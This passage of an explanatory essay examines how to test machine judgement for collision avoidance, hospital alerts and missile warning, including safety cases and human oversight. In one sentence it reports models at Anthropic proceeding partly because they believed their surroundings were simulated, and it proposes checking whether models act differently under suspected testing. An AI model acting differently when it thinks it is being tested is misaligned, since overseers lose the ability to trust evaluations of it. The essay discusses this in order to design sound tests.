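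In the 2012 tests, ACAS X reduced the risk of collision by 47% compared with TCAS and sent 40% fewer alerts. But it gave over a third more instructions than TCAS when two aircraft approached parallel runways, a situation the engineers had left out of the model they used to design it. This was a small version of the moonrise problem, and the engineers caught it because parallel approaches happen every day and appear in the test data.

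EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) tested the version of ACAS X for large aircraft on simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours, based on more than 12 million hours of European radar data. When pilots followed the instructions, ACAS X was 16% to 24% safer than TCAS, and it gave about 60% fewer instructions. It was slightly worse than TCAS between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a warning system. EUROCONTROL recommended accepting it for use in Europe but monitoring it in service, because future traffic might contain risks that the simulations lacked. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has since drafted rules to permit it.

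Proofs about ACAS X also show what Smith's limits mean in practice. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, explain that checking the whole table directly would involve at least half a trillion cases. They instead proved that, in certain regions of the sky, a pilot who follows the instruction has a way to avoid a near collision whatever the other pilot does, provided the other aircraft's manoeuvres stay within limits. The proof needs this condition because no aircraft can be guaranteed safe from one that can always outmanoeuvre it. Earlier proofs had assumed that the other aircraft flew straight.

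These assumptions can fail. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed TCAS and the other followed an air traffic controller who had told them to do the opposite. A system can also fail to prevent a disaster without malfunctioning. In January 2025 a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington. According to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*, the jet's TCAS worked as designed, but it did not tell the pilots to climb or descend because the designers had restricted such instructions by altitude. The NTSB, which investigates American air accidents, later simulated the accident with a newer alerting system on the jet and found that the crew would have received the first alert 59 seconds before the collision.

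### Why simulated attacks are less credible

A simulated encounter between two aircraft is credible because engineers can compare it with a huge number of real ones. Collisions are rare, but aircraft often pass near each other, and a near collision develops in much the same way as a collision. Physics also limits what an aircraft can do in the next minute. Smith himself listed the flight paths of planes approaching an airport among the "relatively systematic" subjects that people can model fairly well, in contrast to conflict negotiations and other situations that depend on people's intentions.

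Parts of a missile attack are systematic too. Countries test their missiles, so a simulation could show quite accurately how hot a rocket motor looks from space and how the missile moves. But a government would have to guess how many missiles an enemy would launch first, whether it would attack the satellites beforehand, and what its leaders would be saying in public. There are no near-attacks to check these guesses against. An enemy who learned which kinds of attack the warning system was designed to recognise could also plan a different one, whereas pilots try to avoid each other.

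Simulation is still useful if engineers vary these guesses. They could test a machine on attacks with one missile, five missiles and a thousand, with and without radar confirmation. If it dismissed every attack with fewer than ten missiles, they would know that its judgement depended on an assumption about enemy strategy. Engineers on ACAS X used adaptive stress testing, in which a learning program searches for the most likely sequence of events that would make the system fail. A similar search could find weaknesses in a machine that judges missile alerts. But simulated attacks cannot count towards the 299 unless there is some reason to believe that they resemble real ones.

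### Parallel running

Parallel running tests the machine on real alerts instead of invented cases. The machine judges each alert as it arrives but takes no action, and engineers later compare its judgements with what happened. To make the comparison fair, the machine should record its judgement before anyone knows the outcome, and operators should not see that judgement before they decide. The replay of recorded flights for ACAS X came close to parallel running, although the engineers already had the recordings when they designed the tests.

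The main advantage of parallel running is that it tests the machine on real events that its designers may not have foreseen. A machine running silently at Thule in October 1960 would have had to judge the radar echoes from the moon, whether or not its designers had thought of them. Parallel running also shows how a machine handles faulty equipment, missing records and busy nights, which designers tend to leave out of tests.

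Silent testing, in which the machine's judgements are recorded but not acted on, works best when the operator's actions do not affect the outcome. If a nurse treats a patient whose alert the machine judged harmless, the patient's recovery may not show whether the machine was right. A hospital could ask independent doctors to review the case without seeing the nurse's or the machine's judgement, though they would have only the recorded information.

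Running a machine alongside human missile-warning operators would test it on plenty of false alarms but no attacks. The US held 1,544 routine missile-warning conference calls in 1979. If a machine judged that many detections without a mistake, its error rate on similar ones would probably be below 0.2%. But a program that labelled every detection a false alarm would do just as well, so the machine would need a separate test with simulated attacks.

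Mixing these tests into the live data would be risky, because that is roughly how NORAD's warning screens came to display a simulated attack in 1979. Keeping the tests on a separate computer is safer but gives the machine a clue that they are tests. In the incidents at Anthropic, models went ahead partly because they believed their surroundings were simulated, so engineers would have to check whether a model judges an attack differently when it suspects the attack is not real.

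### Replaying Petrov's night

A natural test of a language model would be to give it the information Petrov had and ask whether the attack was real. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015), writes that Petrov ignored protocol because he was human, and that a computer in his place would have followed it. This fairly describes a program that applies fixed rules, but it is much less clear that it describes a model that has learned from people's writing, including many accounts of Petrov's decision.

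A model that classifies the 1983 alert as false may only be repeating the recorded outcome from its training data. Changing the names and the date would not help much, because a satellite warning of five missiles with nothing on the radar is easy to recognise. Even without this problem, one correct answer is compatible with an error rate of up to 95%. If the model also got the false alarms of 1960, 1979 and 1980 right, its error rate on false alarms could still be as high as 53%.

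Pairs of new cases that differ in one important fact would be more informative. In one version the radars could not yet have detected the missiles, and in the other they should have detected them but did not. A model with good judgement should be much more doubtful about the second attack. Some pairs should contain a real attack that looks like Petrov's false one, to test whether the model has just learned from stories like his that the right answer is always to reject the alarm. Governments could add false alarms that they have never made public, which no model can have read about.

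### Safety arguments

None of these tests is enough alone, so engineers often combine them in a structured argument called a safety case. It starts with a claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use, divides this into smaller claims, and gives the evidence for each. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS II Post-implementation Safety Case* is an example, written for the earlier collision-avoidance system after it entered service.

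A safety case for a machine that closes heart alerts might need evidence for claims such as these:

- On this ward, the machine closes fewer than 1% of alerts about patients in real danger.
- The patients in the tests resemble the patients whom the ward treats now.
- When the machine lacks an important fact, it passes the alert to a nurse.
- Staff will notice if its performance gets worse, and will switch it off.

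Parallel running could support the first two claims, tests with deliberately missing records could support the third, and regular audits could support the fourth. For a missile-warning machine, one claim would be that the simulated attacks resemble real ones, and nobody could offer much evidence for it. The safety case would at least make this gap obvious, whereas an average score across thousands of tests could hide it.

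A safety case can also become a substitute for evidence. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that engineers often treat good working practices as if they guaranteed a reliable product, although there is little hard evidence of how much those practices help. Nobody collects figures on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false. Littlewood and Strigini recommend that engineers state how confident they are in each claim. A regulator needs to know, for example, whether they are 60% or 99% sure that an error rate is below 1%.

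Their article also shows that reliability requirements can become stricter faster than the ability to test them improves. The safety system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain was allowed to fail once in every 10 million times it was needed. For a newer type of reactor, the limit was once in a billion.

### Which human to compare it with

People more often ask whether a machine's judgement is as good as a person's than whether it is perfect. But operators differ so much that the answer depends on which operator they compare it with.

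The average operator can be a low standard. Most of the bail judges did worse than a simple algorithm, so a machine could beat the average judge and still be worse than the best 10%. A low standard is sometimes reasonable, as in surgery, where Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that people make enough mistakes that a moderately reliable robot would often reduce the risk. If a machine replaces whoever is on duty, the fairest comparison is with those same staff, including the tired and the inexperienced. The machine and the staff should judge the same alerts, and engineers should compare their misses at the same rate of false alarms, much as the bail study compared judges with the algorithm at the same release rate.

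A machine should be judged against the best operator if that person could realistically do the work instead. For example, a group of hospitals could have its most skilled nurses review difficult alerts from a central office. A machine that was better than the average nurse but worse than these experts would then be a poor choice.

Shared errors are also a reason to demand more from a machine than from any one person. Two nurses who each miss 5% of dangers will usually miss them in different patients. If 200 hospitals use the same program, all of them may miss dangers in the same kind of patient, and no colleague will be there to notice the mistake. The average error rate could be the same, but many more dangers would be missed on the worst day.

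When a machine advises an operator, as it will in many workplaces, the two should be tested together. Suppose each misses 10% of dangers and treats 20% of harmless alerts as dangerous, and a hospital responds whenever either one judges an alert dangerous. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 1% of dangers but respond to 36% of harmless alerts. If they always make the same mistakes, the second judge adds nothing. People may also change their minds when they see the machine's answer, as the security analysts in Bono's trial did.

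Aviation researchers already test people and machines together. EUROCONTROL found that the collision-avoidance system ACAS X was about 47% safer than TCAS when one of the two pilots ignored the instruction, a bigger advantage than when both obeyed. Londner and Moss, in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, used radar recordings to model how pilots respond. They warn that simulations that treat all encounters alike can underestimate the risk in encounters where pilots are less likely to respond.

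Nobody knows how often trained missile warning officers would dismiss a real attack, so "as good as a human" does not give engineers a number to aim for.

### Human control as the default

Governments have mostly responded to this uncertainty by promising to keep people in charge. In November 2024 the White House said Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. A reader of *The Moonrise Problem* wrote that the agreement was a reason to sleep better, and asked when anyone would choose a machine over humans. The EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, stay aware of automation bias and override their output, but it exempts systems used only for military purposes.

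Keeping a person in charge is a sensible default when nobody can show that a machine is good enough, but it doesn't limit how much that person relies on AI. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argued that asking whether humans remain in control is not enough. AI is already entering intelligence analysis, targeting and advice to decision-makers, so it can influence how leaders interpret a warning even if it never controls a weapon. The article calls on every nuclear-armed country to carry out fail-safe reviews, which are regular independent checks for ways weapons could be used by accident, by mistake or without permission. It warns that earlier reviews assumed people could test the technology adequately, which may no longer be true.

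Some governments may also see an advantage in giving up control. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) asked British members of parliament and samples of the public to imagine Russian threats during an invasion of Estonia. They found some evidence, though not consistent across the experiments, that people found a nuclear threat more believable when a machine would carry it out automatically. A leader might back down for fear of the consequences, but a computer would not. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such systems, and they note that the public thought automatic threats more likely to lead to accidental war. Even the Soviet Union's "Dead Hand" system, which used sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, passed the decision to an official in a bunker if it lost contact with the leadership.

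The strongest objection to human control as a safeguard is that people rarely test it. The 3 ÷ n rule applies to supervisors as well as machines. If a supervisor catches all ten mistakes planted in a test, their true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. Most organisations have not run even a test that small. Bono's trial, which planted false verdicts, is a rare exception, and the Allegheny County hotline provided another test only because its software broke.

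Hospitals and security teams could run such tests regularly, with safeguards to protect patients and networks, to find out how many of a machine's mistakes their staff catch on a quiet morning and at the end of a night shift. A missile-warning service could do the same in exercises, but it would have to rely on simulated attacks, despite their weaknesses, to test its officers as well as its machines.

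Smith thought that asking a person to make such a decision in a few seconds should worry people for much the same reasons as asking a computer. He suggested that countries use arms treaties to slow their weapons down. Radars would then have time to confirm or contradict the satellites, which would help whether a person or a computer made the decision.
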